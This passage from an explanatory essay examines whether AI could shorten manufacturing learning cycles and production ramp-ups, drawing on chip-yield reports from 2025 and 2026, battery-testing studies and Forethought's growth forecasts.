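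A plant can also run many experiments at the same time. It starts and finishes wafers every day, but the wafers it finishes today reflect decisions that engineers made 12 weeks ago. Engineers can test all eight questions in the example at once and have the answers in 98 days if the questions are independent, but they need eight cycles if each question depends on the answer to the one before.

Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by testing every combination of options at once. With two options per decision, this takes 8 wafers for three decisions and 256 for eight. With five options, it takes 125 wafers for three decisions and 390,625 for eight, before any repeats to average out random variation. Parallel trials can therefore replace a short chain of decisions but not a long one. AI would help by ruling out unlikely options, since going from five options to two for each of eight decisions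 would turn an impossible experiment into an expensive one.

Some work has to wait for earlier work however many wafers the company can afford:

- Engineers cannot study a late step properly until the earlier steps deliver material that is good enough to process.
- A fault that ruins every unit hides the milder faults behind it.
- A durability test counts only for the recipe it used, so a late change to the recipe may mean starting the test again.
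- Customers who have to approve a new plant want to test units from the real line.

### Faults too rare to find early

A line has to make many units before anyone can be confident that a fault is rare. If a fault strikes a share f of units at random, the chance of seeing none in n units is (1 − f)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below f, engineers need a run of faultless units long enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

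n ≈ 3/f

To show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000, a manufacturer needs to test about 30,000 units without finding a fault. If one fault turns up, it needs to test about 47,000 units in total.

How long this takes depends almost entirely on production volume. A battery plant that makes 100,000 cells a day produces 30,000 in about seven hours. The car plant, at roughly 800 cars per working day, would take nearly eight weeks to make that many, and a new robot line that makes 100 robots a month would take 25 years.

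The battery plant's seven-hour figure is misleading, because cells from the same batch of slurry share faults. If one batch in 50 has been bad, the plant needs about 150 good batches in a row to show that bad batches have become rarer, however many cells each batch contains.

AI can sometimes estimate a defect rate from measurements instead of counts of defective parts. Suppose a bolt is too loose if its torque falls below some minimum, and the measured torques follow a bell curve whose average is 3.7 standard deviations above that minimum. About one bolt in 10,000 will then be too loose, and engineers can estimate this rate from a few hundred bolts without waiting for a loose one. The estimate assumes that the bell curve still holds far from the average, where they have no data. It also covers only ordinary variation in torque. If the loose bolts come from a supplier's occasional bad delivery,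 the first few hundred bolts may show no sign of the problem.

Companies rarely hold back a product until they have this evidence. They sell it, and customers find the rare faults, as the crews of the Liberty ships found the fractures. Rare faults therefore limit how soon a manufacturer can know its product is safe more than how soon its line reaches full output. The difference may not matter much for a laptop chip. But for a robot that works next to people, a regulator or an insurer could insist on the evidence first, and the volume needed to gather it would then determine how quickly production could ramp up.

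### Tests that would take years

Some faults appear only after years of use. To find them sooner, engineers run accelerated life tests, in which they age a product faster than its owner would. For faults caused by chemical change they usually raise the temperature and apply the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E/0.0000862) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, and E is the activation energy in electronvolts, which describes how strongly heat speeds up the failure process. With an E of 0.7, a chip tested at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one used at 55°C. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, is then equivalent to about nine years of use.

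If the true E is 0.5, the same six weeks of testing represent only two and a half years of use. Engineers can estimate E by testing at several temperatures, but this requires more tests, and a product may have several failure processes with different values of E. Too much heat also causes failures that would never occur in normal use. Heat often doesn't help in tests of mechanical wear. A robot joint meant to work eight hours a day can run around the clock in a test, so five years of use can be tested in 20 months.

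Software can shorten such tests by recognising early signs of failure. For *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues charged and discharged 124 commercial lithium-ion cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. They trained a model on small changes in the cells' voltage curves over the first 100 cycles, when most cells had not yet lost measurable capacity. The model predicted cells' lifetimes with an average error of 9.1 percent.

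A year later, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) combined these early predictions with Bayesian optimization to search 224 candidate schedules for a way to charge a cell in ten minutes without wearing it out quickly. The search took 16 days, whereas testing every schedule until the cells failed would have taken more than 500. That comparison overstates the time saved in practice, because no sensible engineer would test every schedule to the end. Even so, the software clearly shortened the physical part of each round of learning, because each test could stop after 100 charging cycles.

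Those experiments used one type of small cylindrical cell. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model to predict the life of designs that were new to it. They trained the model on public data from small cylindrical cells, tested it on 123 large, industrial-type pouch cells, and reported an average error of 7.2 percent. They estimate that the method saves 98 percent of the time that normal industrial testing takes.

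If that holds up in factories, a battery maker could learn in days whether a change to its recipe shortens the life of its cells. But the prediction is least reliable for the faults a new line is likely to introduce. For example, a speck of metal from a worn cutting tool can make a cell fail in a way that no cell in the training data did. A careful manufacturer would use early predictions to choose its next change and still run some cells through the full test. This testing need not delay the production ramp-up unless those cells start to fail.

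### Using capacity to learn or to sell

Physical trials also take up machines that could be making products for sale. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Terwiesch and Bohn explain that the ramp-up period matters so much commercially because companies compete on how quickly they reach full volume as well as how quickly they reach the market. They ask how much capacity a plant should give up to experiments at each point in the ramp.

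Suppose a plant can process 1,000 units a week, half of them are good, and a good unit sells for $100. Using a fifth of the capacity for experiments costs 200 × 50% × $100, or $10,000 in lost sales per week. If one week of experiments permanently raises yield by two percentage points, the plant gains 20 good units a week, worth $2,000. The experiments pay for themselves in five weeks, so they would lose money in the product's last month. With 50 weeks of sales ahead, they bring in about ten times what they cost.

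High prices early in the ramp raise the cost of experiments, but low yields reduce it, since half of the units given up would have been scrap anyway. Later, with a yield of 90 percent and a price of $60, the same week of experiments costs $10,800 and brings in only $1,200 a week, so it takes nine weeks to pay off. In this example, early experiments are the better investment even though prices are at their highest. If prices fell much faster, the plant might do better to sell first and learn later. Terwiesch and Bohn solve the general problem with dynamic programming, a method for choosing each period's action that accounts for its effects on all later periods.

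They also model how fast to run the line. A plant that processes 100 units an hour with a yield of 70 percent makes 70 good units an hour. If running at 120 an hour lowers the yield to 55 percent, it makes only 66.

An AI system that needed half as many units to learn the same thing would halve the cost of the experiments in the example and shorten the payback to two and a half weeks. One that only proposed ten times as many changes would not help much, because the plant would have no more machines to test them on. Queues also delay results. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random processing times, waiting and processing together take an average of twice the processing time at a machine that is busy half the time, and ten times the processing time at one that is busy 90 percent of the time. Real plants schedule better than that, but a plant that is selling everything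 it can make will still get experimental results more slowly, unless it delays customers' orders to run the experiments first.

In 2026, experiments competed with sales for chipmakers' wafers. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in January that the company could not fully meet demand and that yields were still lower than he wanted. Every wafer Intel used for an experiment was one it could not sell, but improving yield was among the quickest ways to get more chips from the same factory.

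### The chip ramps of 2025 and 2026

Leading chipmakers have had access to AI tools throughout their latest production ramps, so those ramps are a natural place to look for shorter learning curves. The industry labels each generation of chips with a number that once referred to transistor size. TSMC, Samsung and the young Japanese company Rapidus call their latest generation 2-nanometre, and Intel calls its own 18A.

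| Process | Start of production | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 2-nanometre | Late 2025 | 80 to 90 percent in April 2026 |
| Intel 18A | First products in late 2025 | 70 percent in November 2026 |
| Samsung 2-nanometre | New plant in Taylor, Texas, planned to ramp up in the second half of 2026 | Mid-50s percent in April 2026 |
| Rapidus 2-nanometre | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 | No production yet |

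The figures for TSMC and Samsung come from Korean press reports summarised in TrendForce's *Samsung's Taylor Fab Reportedly Nears 90% Readiness as Tesla Chip Push Advances* (2026). The same article gives 60 percent as the level the industry usually considers necessary for stable mass production. Samsung's figure is for its 2-nanometre process in general, not the plant in Taylor. Tan gave Intel's figure at a conference in Texas, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026).

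TSMC has some evidence of faster learning. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) reported that two quarters before mass production, the 2-nanometre process had fewer defects per square centimetre than the company's three previous major generations had at the same stage, even though it used a new type of transistor. But AnandTech's earlier *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* also described the 5-nanometre process as doing better than the 7-nanometre one, which had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. Improvement over the previous generation is therefore normal for TSMC and does not need a new explanation.

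A new chip generation's early share of revenue is a poor measure of learning because it depends heavily on when large customers such as Apple launch their products. In the second quarter of 2026, the second full quarter after production started, 2-nanometre chips brought in 3 percent of wafer revenue, according to TSMC (2026). The 3-nanometre generation had brought in nothing measurable at the same point in 2023, while the 5-nanometre generation had already reached 8 percent in its first full quarter in 2020.

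TSMC's 2nm production is growing quickly. Sohail (2026) reported in *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month by July. By September, the company was aiming for 120,000 a month by the end of the year, 20 percent above its earlier target, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026). These volumes depend on how many machines TSMC has bought as well as on how fast its engineers learn.

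Intel says the production ramp of its 18A laptop chips is among its fastest in five years. But Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *1Q2026 Earnings Call*, said the same of a server chip made with the older Intel 3 process, which points to strong demand or better management across the company at least as much as to unusually fast learning on 18A. Between the start of the year and July, Intel cut the cost of its main 18A laptop chip by about half. On an ordinary 80 percent learning curve, cost halves when cumulative output grows 8.6-fold, which can easily happen in the first months of a ramp. Intel does not publish its cumulative output, so outsiders cannot tell whether its curve was steeper than usual.

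Neither of the other two companies, Samsung and Rapidus, offers evidence of a shorter ramp. Samsung's Taylor plant was originally due to start in October 2024, and in December 2026 yield was still the main question for customers considering Samsung (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 to about 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting (Wang, 2026, *Rapidus aims for 2nm ramp in FY2027 with fourfold capacity boost*). It has to bring more than 200 machines into production together, and yield is expected to be its hardest problem.

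### Why these ramps say little about AI

Yields from different companies are hard to compare. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is roughly e^(−area × defect density). At 0.09 defects per square centimetre, the same process would yield 91 percent for a chip of 1 square centimetre and 58 percent for one of 6 square centimetres. Tan did not say whether the 70 percent refers to chips that pass basic electrical tests or to the smaller number that also meet their targets for speed and power. In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) had reported market talk of 85 percent for the same process, so either the rumour was wrong or the two figures measure different things.

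All four companies use or are adopting faster computing, but nobody has published how much ramp time it saved. Nvidia's Timothy Costa told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that TSMC uses Nvidia's software for design simulation, and that chipmakers had begun using such tools for inspection and defect detection in the past year or two. Nvidia also works with Rapidus. Samsung announced in October 2025 that it would build a chipmaking "AI factory" with more than 50,000 Nvidia processors. If TSMC and Samsung both have access to Nvidia's tools, the tools are unlikely to explain why TSMC's reported yield was so much higher.

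Intel has worked since July 2025 with PDF Solutions, whose software combines data from machines, inspections and chip tests to find the causes of lost yield. Nenni (2026), in *The Yield Partnership*, writes that this could "potentially shorten learning cycles" but gives no measurement. Over the same period, Intel also had a new chief executive and raised its capital spending for 2026 to more than $20 billion. According to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026), Zinsner also said that the company had tried to take too large a technical step with 18A, and had since concentrated on stabilising the chips' performance before improving yield month by month. Any of these changes could have raised yields without AI.

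Intel's next process, 14A, has the same problem. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* that Zinsner said in August its defects were falling faster than on any Intel process since the 22-nanometre one. The 22-nanometre process was at the same stage in about 2010, so Intel's engineers made comparable progress long before today's AI existed. Tom's Hardware also notes that inspection equipment has changed since then, so Intel may not be counting the same things as defects.

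Even an effect of the size the formula predicts would be hard to detect. Making the analysis ten times faster would shorten the eight-cycle ramp from 784 days to 683, or by about three months, while the Taylor plant alone was delayed by well over a year, for many reasons besides learning. A chipmaker could find out more from its own records if it logged when each result arrived, when engineers chose the next change and when the changed wafers came out. It could then measure h, p and the number of cycles separately, and compare them before and after it introduced an AI tool.

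## Whether AI would shift the curve once or make it steeper

If AI let a manufacturer learn more from every unit, costs might drop once and then follow the old slope, or they might fall by a larger percentage with each later doubling of output. The difference matters most for robots, because robots could build more robots, and lower costs would then make the robot stock grow faster.

Whether AI shifted the curve once or made it steeper would also affect which companies could catch up with their rivals. With a one-time tenfold gain, a company that had built 1,000 robots would have learned as much as a rival without AI learned from 10,000. If AI instead doubled the learning exponent b, the company would have learned as much from its 1,000 robots as the rival learned from a million.

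### Forethought's forecast

The fullest public argument on this question took place in the comments on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson that they describe as rough. The note assumes plentiful AI that thinks as well as top human experts, but no better. At first, this AI directs human workers. Later, robots take over physical work, including making robots, and eventually much smaller machines take over this work.

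The phase with human workers brings a one-time gain. Forethought estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times better run, and twice as many people would do manual work. One commenter objected that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better instructions for their workers would add little.

For the robot phase, Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first is that American manufacturers' plant and equipment is worth about twice the value the sector adds each year, so the sector could reproduce it in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The second is that a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The cost of quickly building new factories raises that to between one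 and two years, and savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one year.

Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same stock can make twice as many in the same time, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so it used figures from other industries. Output had to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve cost in hardware, 1 to 10 times in chemicals and 2 to 10 times in energy. The investment firm ARK Invest estimated that one doubling was enough for robots but did not publish its data. Forethought estimated that the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

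Three doublings of cumulative production to halve the cost is often a useful middle value. It corresponds to a b of 1/3, close to the classic 80 percent curve. Forethought took this value from a study of the whole economy that measured cumulative research spending instead of units made. Applying it to robots therefore assumes that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. AI might break that link by doing much more research per robot, if the research doesn't need more robots to experiment on.

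Robots also share many parts with other products. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year and that a million humanoid robots would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Doubling the number of robots would therefore add almost nothing to camera makers' experience. Early savings would have to come mainly from assembly and specialised parts, so the curve for a whole robot could start flatter than Forethought assumes.

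### How soon growth would run away

A simple equation captures the feedback between experience and growth:

dN/dt = g × N^(1+b)

N is the robot stock as a multiple of its starting size, and g is the initial growth rate. The growth rate at any later time is g × N^b, because cost falls as N^(−b). Without learning, b is zero and growth is exponential. The equation uses the robot stock as a measure of experience, so it does not account for robots that wear out.

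With an initial doubling time of one year, g is 0.69 per year. If b is 1/3, the first three doublings take 2.2 years altogether, the next three take 1.1 years and the three after that take half a year. These times add up to a finite total, so the equation predicts an infinite number of robots at time

1/(b × g) = 1/(0.333 × 0.69) = 4.3 years

No real stock can become infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as energy or construction time, must slow growth by the runaway date at the latest. The stock would already be large by then, since it grows a thousandfold in 3.9 years in the equation.

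The date depends heavily on the curve:

| Doublings of output that halve cost | b | Runaway date |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as ARK Invest estimates for robots | 1 | 1.4 years |
| 3, as in the whole economy | 0.33 | 4.3 years |
| 5, the slow end of Forethought's range | 0.20 | 7.2 years |
| 10, as in wartime unit costs | 0.10 | 14 years |

The wartime figure is Lafond and colleagues' exponent for 523 military products, before any allowance for a time trend.

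The starting speed matters just as much. Forethought mostly puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but in one place says "a few years". With b at 1/3, an initial doubling time of three years instead of one moves the runaway date from 4.3 years away to 13. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, the forum version, a co-author adds that the analysis assumes people reinvest all output in further growth. They now reinvest about 20 percent. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long, which would move the 4.3-year date to about 22 years.

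If AI learns ten times as much from each robot, effective experience is ten times larger. This multiplies the growth rate by 10^(1/3), or 2.15, and brings the date forward from 4.3 years to 2.0. If AI instead doubles b to 2/3, the date is 2.2 years, exactly the same as with a one-time eightfold gain in effective experience.

The size of the gain affects the runaway date more than whether the gain shifts the curve once or makes it steeper. The tenfold gain is only an illustration; in tests on single process steps, AI-chosen experiments have at best roughly halved the number of trials. A twofold gain across all of robot making would move the date to 3.4 years.

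### The argument over the slope

A reader of Forethought's forecast started the exchange about slopes by suggesting that Wright's law should differ between levels of intelligence. The reader thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice, so it should need fewer doublings of output to halve a cost.

The author who replied expected a one-time gain. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each experiment and each unit, it would reach any given cost with a tenth of the output. For example, if human engineers would get the doubling time down to a month once there were 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach that doubling time at 10 billion and then follow the same curve as before.

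The reader tested this idea by reversing it, asking whether ten-year-olds running a robot company with their parents' money would just need to build ten times as many robots to match Tesla's costs. The author conceded that the children might never make a working robot, or might get stuck at a very high cost. By analogy, human engineers might reach a plateau that a superintelligence could pass. But that would mean people and AI follow the same curve and people stop partway, not that AI's curve is steeper.

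The reader also predicted that data on car companies would show different slopes. Dutton and Thomas found a wide range of progress ratios, which supports this prediction but doesn't settle the dispute, because the author expected different slopes too. The author attributes them to different starting points and different amounts learned per unit, and thinks they would disappear if each company's output grew by several more powers of ten. No company's record is long enough to check that.

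The main objection to a permanently steeper slope is that it implies an advantage that never stops growing, and it is hard to see what could cause one. If people have a b of 1/3 and AI has a b of 2/3, AI gets as much from N robots as people get from N². AI would then learn ten times as much per robot as people do over the first ten robots, and a million times as much over the first million.

A smaller change in slope is much more plausible. If AI raised b from 1/3 to 0.4, its advantage per robot would be 4 after a thousand robots and 16 after a million. Runaway would come after 3.6 years instead of 4.3.

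The reader replied that very large ratios occur whenever engineers succeed on the first attempt at something others would achieve only by trial and error. Engineers who know the physics and can measure the materials could build a working rope bridge on the first try, while an ancient community might have needed a thousand failures. The author found this persuasive. People needed far fewer trials after they learned the scientific method, and a superintelligence might similarly discover new ways to develop technology and gain an advantage of perhaps 10,000 to 1. The author wrote that if this advantage arrived gradually, it could look like a permanently steeper curve.

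It could be very hard to tell whether AI had shifted the curve once or made it steeper. Suppose AI's advantage rises steadily from nothing to tenfold while output grows a thousandfold. Cost then falls by a factor of 21.5 instead of 10. Anyone fitting a learning curve to those data would get a b of 0.44 and might conclude that AI had made the curve steeper. They would discover the mistake only if the advantage stopped growing and b returned to 0.33.

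A new factory has some problems that theory can solve in advance, like the rope bridge, and some faults that develop only after a machine has run for a while, like the worn coupling that Tyre and von Hippel describe. The slope depends on which type makes up the remaining cost. If people quickly fix the faults that running the line reveals, leaving hard theoretical work, AI's advantage will grow as the line matures. If AI solves the theoretical problems early, leaving rare or slow physical faults, its advantage will shrink, and its curve could start much lower than a human team's but be flatter.

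In the models of trial and error, b likewise rises only if the lead over random search keeps growing. This might happen if computing power grew faster than the robot stock, so that each robot's data received more and more analysis. If learning per robot rose as the square root of the number of robots, b would go from 1/3 to 1/2. But the extra analysis would have to keep finding something new in the same physical results, and at some point an engineer or an AI system needs a new trial.

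On balance, a one-time gain is the better default for a forecast. It requires only that AI improve learning by a fixed factor, and the measured gains so far are of that kind. A somewhat steeper slope is plausible where AI can use theory to coordinate changes to many linked steps, but nobody has observed this in a factory.

### If physical trials set the pace

Both sides of the exchange assume that more robots bring more learning. People who expect physical experiments to remain the bottleneck can challenge that assumption. Engineers may need the result of a factory's tenth trial to choose the eleventh, and adding a thousand factories does not make the tenth trial finish sooner.

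Several writers who take very fast growth seriously accept part of this argument. Forethought says that some technologies may not speed up until the industrial expansion is under way, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for experiments. Davidson expects AI to accelerate science and technology less than philosophy, because philosophy needs only thinking. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the claim that AI could cause explosive economic growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. But it lists physical bottlenecks in production among the main open questions and says that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

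Under a strict version of the bottleneck, cost depends on the number of learning cycles completed one after another, not on the number of robots. The growth equation then has no runaway date. Suppose the industry has completed 12 cycles, completes another 12 each year, and has a b of 1/3. After five years it has completed 72 cycles, six times as many as at the start, so its growth rate is 6^(1/3), or about 1.8, times the original. The robot stock has grown about 170-fold, compared with 32-fold without learning.

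AI would still help a great deal in this version. If it halved the length of each cycle, the stock would grow about 450-fold in the same five years. To do that, AI would have to shorten the physical work as well as the thinking.

The strict version is too pessimistic, because a larger industry can run more trials at once. One commenter on the forum imagined tiny machines testing a billion designs in parallel, so even poor guesses would be productive. But parallel trials cannot replace a long series of decisions that each depend on the one before, or shorten a durability test. Actual growth would probably lie between the strict version and the equation in which every extra robot adds to learning.

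### Adding the time to build a factory

Even if learning were instant, building the factories would take time. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* mentions factory build times and regulation as bottlenecks that sceptics expect to slow AI's effect on the economy. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at best, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States can take six to ten months.

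Suppose a robot factory takes nine months to build and qualify, and each existing factory can equip only one new one in that time. The stock can then double at most once every nine months. With b at 1/3, the growth rate reaches this limit after 1.1 years, when the stock is 2.4 times its original size. From then on, growth is exponential. Robots continue to get cheaper, but this no longer makes the stock grow faster.

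That assumption may be too strict, because cheaper robots and machines would let each factory equip several new ones at once. In a looser version, factories open in generations nine months apart, and all the output of one generation goes into the next:

next stock = stock + g × 0.75 × stock^(1+b)

Here too, the stock cannot become infinite in a finite time, because it is finite after every generation and each generation takes nine months. But growth can become extremely fast. With b at 1/3, the stock grows 1.5-fold in the first generation, 2.3-fold in the sixth and 6.9-fold in the tenth.

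| Kind of learning | Runaway date with no build time | Stock after 4.5 years, at most doubling every nine months | Stock after 4.5 years, any number of new factories per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary curve, b = 1/3 | 4.3 years | 56 times | 35 times |
| One-time tenfold gain | 2.0 years | 64 times | 2,600 times |
| Doubled b | 2.2 years | 60 times | 390 times |

Under the strict limit, the slope of the learning curve hardly matters. All three kinds of learning lead to a stock around 60 times larger, because construction time limits growth almost from the start. In the looser version, learning matters again, and the one-time gain is well ahead after 4.5 years because it helps from the first day. Doubling b overtakes it by year six, when the stock has grown about 3 million-fold, compared with 1.7 million-fold for the one-time gain, although energy or materials would surely have limited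 growth before then. The ordinary curve does slightly worse in the looser version than under the strict limit, because new robots add nothing to output until the next generation of factories opens.

Whether AI would shift the learning curve once or make it steeper depends on how many projects people can start at the same time. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, a reader objected that a new mine takes more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. An author replied that the number of robots could still double every year despite three-year builds, if people opened enough mines in each three-year cycle to raise capacity eightfold.

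The reply's arithmetic is correct, but planners and every supplier in the chain would have to start building for eight times today's demand three years before that demand existed. Exploration would also have to take less than a decade, or the industry would have to rely on deposits that geologists already know about.

Wartime production shows that output can double in less time than it takes to build a new plant. By Denain and Rivière's figures, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, or doubled about every eight months. A new shipyard at the time took about a year to get going. The United States achieved this growth partly by converting car factories. A robot industry could also do that at first, but it would have to build new plants once it had used up the suitable ones.

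Some physical limits cap the growth rate no matter how many projects run in parallel. Another commenter said that a solar panel takes between one and four years to generate the energy needed to make another panel. If it takes one year, panels used only to power the production of more panels could double in number about every eight months. Doubling would take longer if they also had to power the rest of the factory. A robot industry could draw on existing power stations for a while, and better panels might generate the needed energy sooner. Others in the discussion noted that some plant species double within days, so a much shorter time is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build panels like that.

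### What the build times leave open

Denain and Rivière base their figures on an expansion run by ordinary engineers, managers and workers. They mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which they expect to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. Six to nine months is therefore a good estimate of what the fastest human builders achieve, but a construction site managed by AI might take less time.

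Denain and Rivière still expect rapid growth. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production might be around 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, and if demand surged then, Denain and Rivière think it could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Production would have to double every six to eight months for three years, without superhuman planning. The tightest constraint they find is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, and they think a demand surge could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

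Forethought estimates that doubling the robot stock in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. It expects this to be very expensive and probably to require significant new technology. AI could reduce waiting time between contractors, find errors in plans and keep crews working day and night, but concrete would still need time to cure, and suppliers would still need time to build and deliver machines.

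Construction time also leaves out much of the ramp-up. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest examples in the Epoch AI report, took eight months to go from groundbreaking to trial production, which is when a new line's learning starts. If reaching full output took another 12 months, each generation of factories would take 20 months. Under the strict limit of one new factory per existing factory in each generation, the number of factories would then grow eightfold in five years.

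Halving the ramp-up to six months would shorten each generation to 14 months, and the stock would grow about 20-fold in the same five years. This gain comes from getting each new line working sooner, whether AI shifts the cost curve once or makes it steeper. A robot maker with limited engineering time might therefore gain more from a faster start-up at every plant than from a further cut in the cost of each robot.
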